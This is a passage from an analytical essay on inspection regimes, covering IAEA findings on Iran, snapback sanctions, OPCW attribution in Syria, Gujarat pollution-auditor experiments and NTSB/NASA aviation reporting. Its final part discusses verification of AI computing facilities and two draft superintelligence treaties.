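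The attack came less than a day after the vote, but Israel had decided on it months earlier. Netanyahu said on 13 June that he had ordered the strikes the previous November and had planned them for late April (Hatem 2025, *Netanyahu says Israel ordered Iran strikes six months ago*). Other accounts support him, though he may have wanted to look far-sighted. Two unnamed sources in The Nightly's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* said that Israeli officials had decided by March to strike by June at the latest, before Iran could rebuild its air defences. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, attributes the choice of day mainly to cooperation with Washington and notes that President Trump's 60-day deadline for the nuclear talks had just expired.

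The deadline and the vote fell so close together that we cannot tell from the dates which of them mattered to the planners, or whether either did. Grossi's report cannot have caused a decision that Israel had made months before he wrote it. A similar coincidence occurred the following year, when he issued a regular quarterly report, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked again. The agency reports every three months on a country under threat of war, so sooner or later one of its reports will come out just before an attack.

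The finding gave no legal authority for the attack, because international law allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and the Board had not even referred the case to the Council. It may still have made the attack easier to defend politically. *Israel's attack on Iran* (Monash Lens, 2025) judged that it provided "legal cover", but nobody has measured its political effect. As with Butler's report on Iraq in 1998, the attackers had made their plans before the inspectors reported.

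A narrower version of Iran's charge deserves more attention. The Board's resolution left out the reassuring part of Grossi's May report, which said the agency had no credible indications of an ongoing secret nuclear weapons programme. The resolution mentioned that the old programme had ended in the early 2000s and otherwise listed failures. Someone who read only the resolution would have been more alarmed than someone who read the report. Boards could avoid this by attaching the inspectors' own statement of what they had looked for and not found.

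### Iran suspends cooperation

The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Tehran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

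Grossi had in fact told the Board on 13 June that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and had recalled resolutions in which the agency's members called such attacks a violation of international law. But he did not name and condemn the attackers. An inspectorate that wants to keep every government's trust will tend to speak in general terms like these, but a country being bombed is unlikely to find them adequate.

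Inspectors soon returned to some sites the attacks had not damaged. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, including the bombed ones, but it lasted only a few weeks.

### How "snapback" turned the veto around

In 2015 the Western governments wanted to be sure that sanctions would return if Iran cheated. Under the usual rules they would have needed a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore reversed the question. The Council would vote on whether to keep sanctions lifted, and if it could not agree, they would come back:

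1. A party to the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another party.
2. A period of 30 days begins. If no Council member has proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes. The resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it.
4. If it passes, nothing changes. If it fails, the old sanctions apply again when the 30 days are over.

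Under step 3, any permanent member that wanted sanctions back could use its veto to restore them. Russia and China could still argue, delay and vote as they pleased, but inaction now helped the members that wanted sanctions.

Britain, France and Germany sent their notification on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the procedure was due to expire. They offered to wait if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran signed the Cairo agreement twelve days later, which suggests the threat had some effect, although Iran had other reasons to want calm that September.

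The three governments did not think the Cairo agreement was enough. On 19 September only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, while nine voted against and two abstained. The resolution was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. Nine votes are just enough to pass an ordinary resolution, but if the same nine members had tried to impose sanctions that way, Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions also failed, and they returned on 28 September.

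The mechanism had its intended legal effect. It revived six resolutions that restored economic sanctions and required Iran to halt all enrichment, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *IAEA passes resolution demanding nuclear access from Iran; Tehran rejects*. The resolutions have no end date, and lifting them takes a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France can now veto.

The Security Council's restored ban on enrichment did not get inspectors into the bombed plants. Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement and formally ended it on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against Iran. The agency lost its best chance of checking whether Iran obeyed the ban just as the ban returned. In June 2026 Grossi reported that he could not verify whether Iran had suspended enrichment.

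Snapback was useful as a threat, but its users could restore only all six resolutions or none, so they could not reward a partial step like Cairo with a lighter penalty. One government could also start the process on its own belief that a violation had occurred, without a finding from any inspectorate. Such a second check makes alarms more reliable when violations are rare. The danger of a false accusation was small in 2025 because Iran's breaches of the deal's enrichment limits were publicly known, but it might not be small in another agreement.

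Even an automatic rule depends on other governments accepting that someone has validly triggered it. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, two years after leaving the deal, and nearly all the other Council members ignored the attempt. Iran, Russia and China still reject the legality of the 2025 notification, which gives any country that wants to trade with Iran an excuse to do so.

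### Fifteen months from finding to referral

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes that the Board still has wide discretion over when a violation becomes reportable, and apparently over how long it can then wait to report it. It waited through June, September and November 2025, and then March and June 2026.

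Meanwhile, the inspectors lost most of their remaining access. They stopped work again after the attacks of 28 February 2026. They visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant from 1 to 3 June, but Iran had given them no information about any of its other declared facilities. On 10 June the Board repeated its finding and again postponed the referral, in a resolution passed by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions (IAEA, 2026). Iran allowed no inspections over the following three months.

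On 9 September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The four Western sponsors argued that reporting was a "mandatory obligation" and that the Board had repeatedly given Iran more time without getting more cooperation, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They said that Grossi and his team had done their job and that it was time for the Board to do the same.

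| Country | Finding of non-compliance | Referral | Time between them | Response of the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | April 1993 | April 1993 | None | A call to comply, without penalties |
| Iran | September 2005 | February 2006 | Four months | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Iran | June 2025 | September 2026 | Fifteen months | Observers expected Russia and China to block any |

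The Board's speed seems to have mattered less than whether the permanent members agreed. They did not agree in 2026, and Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in the Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). By then, snapback had already restored the sanctions that a referral is normally meant to bring about.

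Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, wrote that the sponsors had attacked safeguarded facilities, disrupted verification and then used "that very disruption as a pretext", Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance* reported. The four governments did not mention the attacks when they introduced the resolution, although one of them had carried some out.

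His objection does not apply to the original finding, which concerned uranium traces that Iran had failed to explain for years before it was bombed. It is stronger against the later complaint about access, but does not answer all of it. The agency lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks left undamaged, and Iran could have sent a written account of its uranium without giving inspectors access to damaged buildings.

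Iran had a reason to withhold that account even if it wanted no bomb. In November 2025 the Board had asked Grossi to include the locations of the enriched uranium in his quarterly reports. Those reports go to governments that include the United States, and the Board released the June 2026 report to the public. A government that expects another air raid will hesitate to supply such a list, which makes this a clear case of the transparency–security trade-off. The agency could instead keep the locations secret and report only whether the quantities match. Iran would then have to trust the agency to keep the secret, and by that time it had little trust in the agency. Its ambassador said the referral had ruined confidence in the agency's "independence, impartiality, and credibility", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

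Some contact continued after the referral. Inspectors were back at Bushehr from 12 to 15 September, days after the vote. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) calls this their only visit since the strikes of 2025, although the agency's own reports describe earlier visits since then. But the uranium that worries governments is not at Bushehr, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

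Before the first attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* cites an IAEA yardstick by which that would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran has verified the stockpile since then. In a report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, and he suggested "incremental steps" for the inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran answered that inspections could not resume while the United States threatened it.

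### Naming the culprit in Syria

Nuclear inspectors who find uranium in a warehouse usually know which government is responsible for the warehouse. But during the Syrian civil war, chemical weapons inspectors could prove that gas had killed people in a town without knowing which side had released it.

At first, inspectors in Syria were not allowed to say who had carried out chemical attacks. In 2013 a UN team confirmed four attacks, including one that killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under pressure from Washington and Moscow. In 2014 the OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether later attacks had happened, but it did not name the attackers either. The mission had confirmed 20 of 74 alleged attacks by March 2025, according to nonproliferation-elearning.eu's *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and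 enforcement*.

The limit made it easier for Syria and Russia to tolerate the mission. It also meant that the mission confirmed attacks without identifying the attacker, so the Convention's members could not hold Syria in breach for an attack its enemies might have carried out.

In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia voting in favor, set up a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the OPCW and the UN to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It identified those responsible in six of the eleven cases it investigated, blaming the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. When Western governments proposed sanctions based on its early findings in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them. That autumn Russia vetoed the mechanism's renewal three times, and it closed. The first veto came two days before the mechanism blamed Syria for a sarin attack on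 the town of Khan Shaykhun.

The mechanism's design was weak because the Security Council decided both whether it continued and whether anyone acted on its findings. A government with a veto could therefore shut it down if it disliked the findings. In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of which has a veto in that body, voted 82 to 24 to give their own Secretariat the power to assign blame. Russia protested that only the Security Council could do that.

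By early 2025, the new Investigation and Identification Team had named the Syrian government as the user of chemical weapons in five cases and Islamic State in one. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, recommended limits on chemical trade with it and took the matter to the UN. These penalties, which members could impose themselves, were weak. Syria kept refusing to deal with the team until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The interim government then promised to cooperate and eliminate what remained of the chemical weapons programme.

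#### The dispute over Douma

The most disputed attack took place on 7 April 2018 in Douma, outside Damascus, and killed dozens of people. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the town. These three countries, all powerful members of the OPCW, had therefore staked their reputations on what the inspectors would find before the inspectors had reported anything.

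In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two months later an internal paper leaked in which Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, concluded that someone had more probably placed the two gas cylinders by hand than dropped them from the air, which would have pointed to a staged attack. Another former inspector complained that managers had removed doubts from an early draft. The OPCW's director general, Fernando Arias, stood by the report and said that neither man had seen much of the later evidence. In January 2023 the attribution team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people. Syria and Russia rejected that conclusion.

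The later investigation was longer and drew on much more evidence than Henderson's paper, so it is the better guide to what happened. The OPCW's handling of the disagreement was less convincing. Arias explained that Henderson's assessment pointed towards attribution, which lay outside the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate, and had it passed to the new team. But how a cylinder ended up on a roof is also evidence of whether there was an attack. Only the government's side had aircraft, so showing that the cylinder had fallen from one would practically identify the culprit. The rule against naming a culprit gave managers a formal reason to leave a relevant dissent out of the report, and it gave the OPCW's critics a reason to suspect bad faith.

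#### Had the inspectorate become a prosecutor?

The attribution team's work looks more like a detective's than a prosecutor's, since the team doesn't choose whom to charge or argue for a conviction. It works on attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission has examined and has blamed both sides. Its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is too low for a criminal conviction, and member states still decide what to do about its findings. But the 2018 decision also required the Secretariat to share evidence with a UN body that prepares files for prosecutors.

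Naming a culprit is part of judging compliance rather than enforcing it, and in a civil war nobody can judge compliance without saying who carried out an attack. Silence about the culprit mostly protected the side that had carried out more of the attacks, so it was not neutral either.

Attribution did make the organisation a more obvious target. Revill and colleagues warn that improvised arrangements are more open to criticism, particularly in times of political tension. Both Syrian arrangements were improvised, and member states created the second over the objections of Russia, the accused government's main ally. Negotiators would do better to agree on the power to attribute violations before anyone knows who will be accused. They could also give attribution to a separate team from the start, with access to all the raw evidence, and have it publish serious dissents beside its conclusions.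 This would not have satisfied Russia over Douma, but there would have been less to leak if the dissents had already been published.

### Ignored findings and convenient ones

Many of the findings on Syria and Iran led to little or nothing. The opposite danger is that a government that has already decided to attack could use the inspectors' words to justify it. Stronger wording and a clear verdict make a finding harder to ignore, but also easier for such a government to quote when it attacks.

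In its June 2025 resolution, the Board publicly declared a violation but gave nobody the task of responding, because it kept the referral in reserve to leave room for diplomacy. An immediate referral would probably not have stopped Israel, which was ready to strike, and might have ended the talks sooner. But when a board announces a violation and holds back the lawful next step, others can claim that they are taking that step themselves.

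A fixed period would be better than either instant referral or open-ended delay. The board could give the accused state, say, 90 days to remedy the violation, after which the case would go forward unless a majority voted to extend the period. Governments would have to defend each extension in public. The response could also begin by default, as it does under snapback, but only if an independent finding triggers it instead of one party's complaint, and if the first penalties are small enough to reverse when the state takes a partial step toward compliance.

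None of this would separate the people who make the finding from those who might use force. IAEA inspectors cannot use force, but the United States sponsored the resolution of 12 June 2025 and bombed Iran ten days later. A board without the great powers would have little influence. The great powers could still leave the drafting to members with less at stake, and they would lose nothing by doing so if the evidence is as good as they think.

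A regime is moving towards findings that nobody acts on if its board keeps extending deadlines while the inspectors' access shrinks, or if its enforcing body has already vetoed a response to the same evidence. The other danger shows in how governments use the reports. They quote the verdict without the inspectors' caveats, or they describe a failure to verify as proof of a weapon. Sometimes a government announces what it will do before the inspectors have reached the site, as three did over Douma.

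## Choosing and paying inspectors: evidence from pollution audits and aviation

Governments paid almost all the inspectors described so far, either directly or through an international organisation. Within a country, the inspected party often pays instead. Companies hire the accountants who audit their books, and in some countries factories hire the firms that measure their pollution. These auditors usually can't punish anyone, and may have no connection with the agency that can. But they have a reason to please the company, because it can hire someone else next year.

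Alternatively, companies can pay into a common fund while an outside body assigns the auditors, the enforcing agency can employ inspectors itself, or a legislature can fund a separate agency. These arrangements are hard to compare in arms control because each treaty usually has only one inspectorate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers ran two systems side by side.

### When the polluter picks the auditor

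In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years and allowed it to ban auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, the regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely looked at them. Plant owners went to court to have the audits abolished because the regulator did not follow them up, but they lost.

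Audit prices were also suspiciously low. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

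1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of doing the work and left a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

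Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The results for airborne particles were especially bad. Auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors apparently made up numbers low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention.

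| | Plant chooses and pays | Assigned, centrally paid and re-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit in the re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings within the limit six months after the last audits | 57% | 60% (difference not statistically significant) |

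The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had. The improvement therefore can't have come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This is encouraging for designers of inspectorates, because they can change inspectors' incentives more easily than their characters.

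The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed, but there are some clues. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, though the researchers did not randomise that change separately. Auditors who had recently been through a re-check became more accurate at their old-system plants too, apparently because they realised someone might check them there. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an unsupervised auditor could keep the extra money. Random assignment alone would also have left room for bribes. It would therefore be wrong to credit the whole result to the auditors' independence, because the new system also supervised them much more closely.

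In each year of the trial, between a quarter and just over a third of plants submitted no audit, even though the official penalty was closure. The share did not differ significantly between the two groups. Some of these plants claimed they were not eligible, and others had shut down. But the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants were the most likely to stay out under the old system, and better auditors will not help much if such plants can still avoid audits.

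### Why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers themselves measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in wastewater, and it came from the plants with the highest readings. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. They had good evidence, however, that the extreme readings were real.

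Plants slightly over the limit hardly changed, perhaps because the regulator rarely responded harshly to small violations. The researchers used the regulator's records to link thousands of inspections to the action that followed, which ranged from a warning letter to an order to cut off the plant's electricity. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, and in over 70% when a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

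This is reasonable, because closing a factory puts people out of work, and few officials would do that over a reading 20% above the limit. But the regulator had few moderate penalties, so a plant slightly over the limit could expect little more than a letter even if its auditor told the truth. In terms of the deterrence formula, the new system raised d, the chance of detection, for every plant, but pollution fell only where r and L, the chance and severity of punishment, were also high.

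A second experiment with the same regulator tested whether more frequent visits would help. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate at which the regulator's own inspectors visited a group of plants, choosing the targets of the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers think the extra visits went to the wrong plants, since inspectors found fewer extreme violators on random visits than on visits the regulator targeted itself. They estimate that targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, but this estimate relies on a model of the regulator's behavior and is less certain than the experimental results.

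The two studies' findings on randomness are compatible because they randomised different things. Assigning auditors at random stopped plants from shopping for a lenient one, while choosing plants at random wasted the regulator's knowledge of which were likely to be dirty. An inspectorate could therefore assign its staff by lottery and still choose sites based on suspicion.

An inspection regime should probably keep some random visits alongside targeted ones. Officials who are free to choose targets can also avoid inspecting their friends, and random visits give a less biased estimate of how common violations are. In arms control, random visits also allow inspection without implying that a state is suspected of cheating, which may justify some loss of efficiency.

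The first experiment shows that auditors report more honestly when the inspected party loses control over them. Both experiments show that information changes behaviour mainly when somebody is likely to act on it. Neither tested whether inspectors should have the power to punish, because the auditors in the first had no such power under either system and the inspectors in the second worked for the enforcing agency throughout.

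### Crash investigators and aviation police

American aviation separates investigation from punishment more deliberately. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules, licenses pilots and airlines, and can fine them or take their licences away. In 1974 Congress passed a law removing the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA.

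One reason to separate accident investigators from regulators is that the regulator may have contributed to the accident, a concern that rarely comes up in arms control. The FAA approves aircraft designs and also runs air traffic control. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had descended too early after misunderstanding what the controller's clearance allowed. The NTSB found that the FAA had known for years that pilots and controllers understood such clearances differently and had not fixed the problem, a finding that an FAA investigator would have had to make against his own employer.

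The NTSB does have some power to punish, but mainly to protect its investigations. Title 49 of the U.S. Code sets a civil penalty of up to $1,000 a day for breaking certain rules on accident investigations, and a prison term of up to ten years for knowingly hiding or removing part of a crashed aircraft. UNSCOM had no comparable legal protection against obstruction, but the NTSB's example shows that an inspectorate can have it without being able to punish the conduct it is investigating.

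Another exception to the split is that pilots can appeal to the NTSB when the FAA suspends their licences, so the board that investigates accidents also reviews punishments. Its administrative law judges hear these appeals in court-like hearings.

In the same title of the U.S. Code, Congress also barred the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil action for damages over the accident. A victim's family can sue the airline but cannot show the jury the NTSB's view of who made the mistake. If a court admits a cockpit voice recording as evidence because a fair trial requires it, the court must keep the recording under seal.

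In practice it has been difficult to decide what counts as part of a report. According to CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court*, judges may admit at most the factual portions, never the opinion on probable cause. NTSB regulations, quoted in a newsletter from Alan Armstrong Law, define a "Board action report" as the one containing the Board's determinations. The Board does not object when lawyers use its investigators' separate factual reports. But Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report and Expert Opinion That Relied on It* describes a case in Washington state where one side argued that it was relying only on factual findings, and the judge still struck out the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

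These limits give people only partial protection, because they cover lawsuits for damages but not FAA penalties or criminal trials. Investigation and punishment are legally and organisationally separate, but much of the information is shared. FAA staff can take part in the NTSB's investigations, so the FAA may learn what a pilot tells an NTSB investigator, although the law keeps FAA staff out of the decision on probable cause. The NTSB also publishes its findings, and a finding of "pilot error" can end a career even without a court case.

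The NTSB also borrows expertise from companies with a stake in the result. *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, published by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, notes that manufacturers get access to investigations and regularly comment on the final report, whereas pilots and their families rarely do. AOPA represents pilots, so it has reason to complain, but the imbalance matters. Boeing's engineers know more about a Boeing aircraft than anyone else, but they work for a company that the report may blame. UNSCOM faced a similar problem with the governments that lent it experts.

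International rules follow the same approach. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of accident investigation and states that it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." States must keep investigations separate from any proceedings that apportion blame. They can still prosecute, but they are supposed to use different people and a separate procedure.

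Separating the two bodies also has a drawback, because the FAA can reject or delay what the NTSB recommends. In July 1996 the centre fuel tank of TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York, killing 230 people. That December the NTSB recommended making the vapour in fuel tanks less likely to ignite. The FAA ordered work on possible ignition sources in 2001, but did not issue a general rule on flammable vapour until 2008. Unlike the NTSB, it had to consider the cost to airlines and whether the technology was ready. The law requires a formal answer to NTSB recommendations within 90 days, which makes it hard to ignore them quietly but does not require anyone to accept them.

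### Why pilots would rather tell NASA

Some weeks before the 1974 TWA crash near Dulles, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1975 the FAA set up a programme to collect reports of such near misses and promised not to punish most people who reported one. Pilots were wary, because they would be confessing to the agency that could take away their licences.

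The FAA therefore asked NASA, the American space agency, to receive the reports instead. NASA understood aviation but had no power over pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and has since received well over a million reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to its database. Pilots have used the system even though the FAA, the enforcer, pays for it. Keeping their names from the FAA seems to have mattered more than who provided the money.

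Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and strays into restricted airspace. She reports it to NASA, which returns a dated slip as proof and keeps no record of her name. If the FAA later identifies her from radar data, it can still find that she broke the rules and put this on her record. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets the conditions in its published policy:

- the violation was inadvertent
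- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unfit to fly
- the FAA has not found her in violation of the rules in the previous five years
- she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it

A pilot who entered the airspace on purpose would get no such protection. Federal regulations also forbid the FAA to use NASA's reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities without removing the names.

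The system's effect on safety is harder to judge. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, simulators and air traffic control have improved too, and no country ran a controlled trial. The number of reports also doesn't measure how often a mistake happens, because some pilots report everything and others nothing. The change from the FAA to NASA is still useful evidence about trust, because the promise of leniency had not been enough while the enforcer was collecting the reports.

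### Who should choose the inspector, and with whose money

The evidence is strongest against letting the inspected party choose the inspector. Who bears the cost seems to matter less than who controls the payment. The researchers in Gujarat raised the money for the audits themselves, but a permanent system could charge every plant a compulsory fee, set in advance, and have another body assign the auditors. Plants would then pay for their audits but could not reward lenient auditors. The fee has to cover the cost of the work, or auditors will again have a reason to skip it.

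An enforcing agency that employs inspectors directly avoids this problem and can use what it knows to target visits. But people will be less willing to tell it about their mistakes, and it may overlook its own. An inspectorate with separate public funding, such as the NTSB, handles both of these problems better, but whoever controls its budget can weaken it if it becomes inconvenient. A treaty body that depends on a few large contributors is particularly vulnerable.

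Whoever pays, someone other than the inspector should re-check part of the work. The Gujarat researchers warned that the people doing re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors, and their two-year trial was too short to find out. They estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. They called these numbers "far from definitive", but re-checking even one reading in five was clearly affordable.

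Several signs that Gujarat's audit system was failing would have been visible without an experiment. Audits cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include, results clustered just below the legal limit, and the regulator had stopped reading the reports. In a confidential reporting system, a sudden fall in reports after a well-known punishment would also be a warning sign, even if it looked like an improvement in safety.

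These results will not carry over easily to treaties. Gujarat's plants and American pilots both operate under a functioning state. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about one in ten of the plants that submitted audits, so owners knew it could act. Pilots need a licence from the same government that asks for their reports. No authority has comparable power over a government that breaks a treaty.

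With hundreds of plants and three visits a year, domestic regulators also soon learn which auditors are inaccurate. A treaty inspectorate may investigate one serious violation in a decade, and the violator will usually be trying to hide it. Most pilots who misread a chart want to avoid doing it again, so confidential reporting is a better model for handling the honest mistakes that Abram and Antonia Chayes described than for handling deliberate cheating.

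Finally, an engineer can take a second sample of wastewater ten days after the first and compare the results. Much treaty evidence disappears sooner or is harder to measure. At the Turquzabad warehouse, for example, a second team could not have re-checked what Iran had already moved.

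## Designing inspections of AI computing facilities

A data centre is harder to re-check than a factory's wastewater but easier than the warehouse at Turquzabad. The chips stay in their racks, so two teams can count them on different days and compare the totals. But a finished calculation leaves nothing to check unless somebody kept a record. Inspectors therefore need a way to learn what the chips did in the past, as well as which chips exist and where they are.

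To count the hardware, Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests a "Hardware Inventory Report", modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA. The operator of a data centre would list its chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment, and send the list to the inspectorate in confidence. Krawec rates the idea as hard to put into practice for now, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists. A rival who saw an inventory could work out how large a training run the company could attempt. The rival could also guess the kind of work from the networking equipment, since training a model takes much faster connections between chips than running one. A data centre's address is less of a commercial secret, but an air force could use it to target the site.

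Checking what the chips did is harder and exposes more. Baker and colleagues describe a method in which sensors on the power supply help estimate how much work the chips did in total. The operator declares its jobs, and inspectors re-run random pieces of them to check that they produce the claimed results. If the chips did more work than the declared jobs can explain, they also ran something undeclared. But re-running a piece of a training run requires the company's real code, data and model.

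The re-runs would therefore take place on a small "trusted cluster". The inspecting side supplies and guards its chips so that nobody can fake the results. The inspected side controls the room and the cables so that only an agreed amount of information gets out, ideally a single yes or no. If the answer is unclear, the two sides could allow a few kilobytes. That might be enough to leak an algorithm, but a large model would take terabytes. Such a cap partly provides the "filterability" that Mark Daley called for in War on the Rocks, because the inspected side can measure what leaves the room. It is less useful in a dispute, when other governments will want to know the reasons for a "no".

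Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checking: power sensors, security features inside the chips, taps on the data that passes between chips, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three rely on people and could start soon, but the hardware for the first three still needs a lot of development.

### Two drafts with different councils

Two draft treaties set out an AI inspectorate article by article. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human ability at every mental task. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two drafts share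 much of their wording and differ mainly in who holds power.

Both drafts ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading model. Developers may carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if they report them first. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored building.

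The book's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency that resembles the OPCW. Its executive council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but no member has a veto. A majority can approve a challenge inspection or find a violation. The agency keeps what it learns about declared training runs confidential unless it determines that a run breaks the treaty, in which case it gives every member enough information to judge for itself.

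In MIRI's version, the council begins with two members, the United States and China. They must agree on every decision, and each can veto what the technical body does. That body coordinates inspections and must pass everything it receives to the two governments, which also run their own verification. After the scandal over UNSCOM, the UN's reviewers wanted intelligence to flow only into the inspectorate, but MIRI's version also sends it out to the two countries with the most to gain from a competitor's secrets.

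Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, a developer anywhere in the coalition must give the technical body access to all its training code and data before starting a reportable run. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for requiring both approvals, since they expect Washington and Beijing to insist on verification based on their own analysis, as Washington and Moscow did under their nuclear treaties. But the terms are harder on other countries, because a Chinese or American inspector could block a French company's project. The code that developers share may contain fewer secrets than it does today, because these runs can use only techniques on an approved list, but the data could still be valuable.

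The book's treaty is less strict about permission. If the agency has not responded after 30 days, the developer may go ahead, although the agency can extend the period. Under both drafts, the technical staff can also order a pause if a model in training shows worrying abilities. If they cannot be sure enough what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off. Inspectors can therefore impose a heavy burden on an owner because they are uncertain, without finding a violation.

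MIRI's consensus rule would let China or the United States block both challenge inspections of its own facilities and findings against it. If American intelligence believed that China had a hidden cluster, for example, inspectors could go in only if China agreed. Scher and colleagues took the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model, but the Convention gives the accused state no such veto. The book's treaty avoids this problem, but neither country seems likely to let a majority of other governments send inspectors into its military data centres.

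### Attacks without a referral

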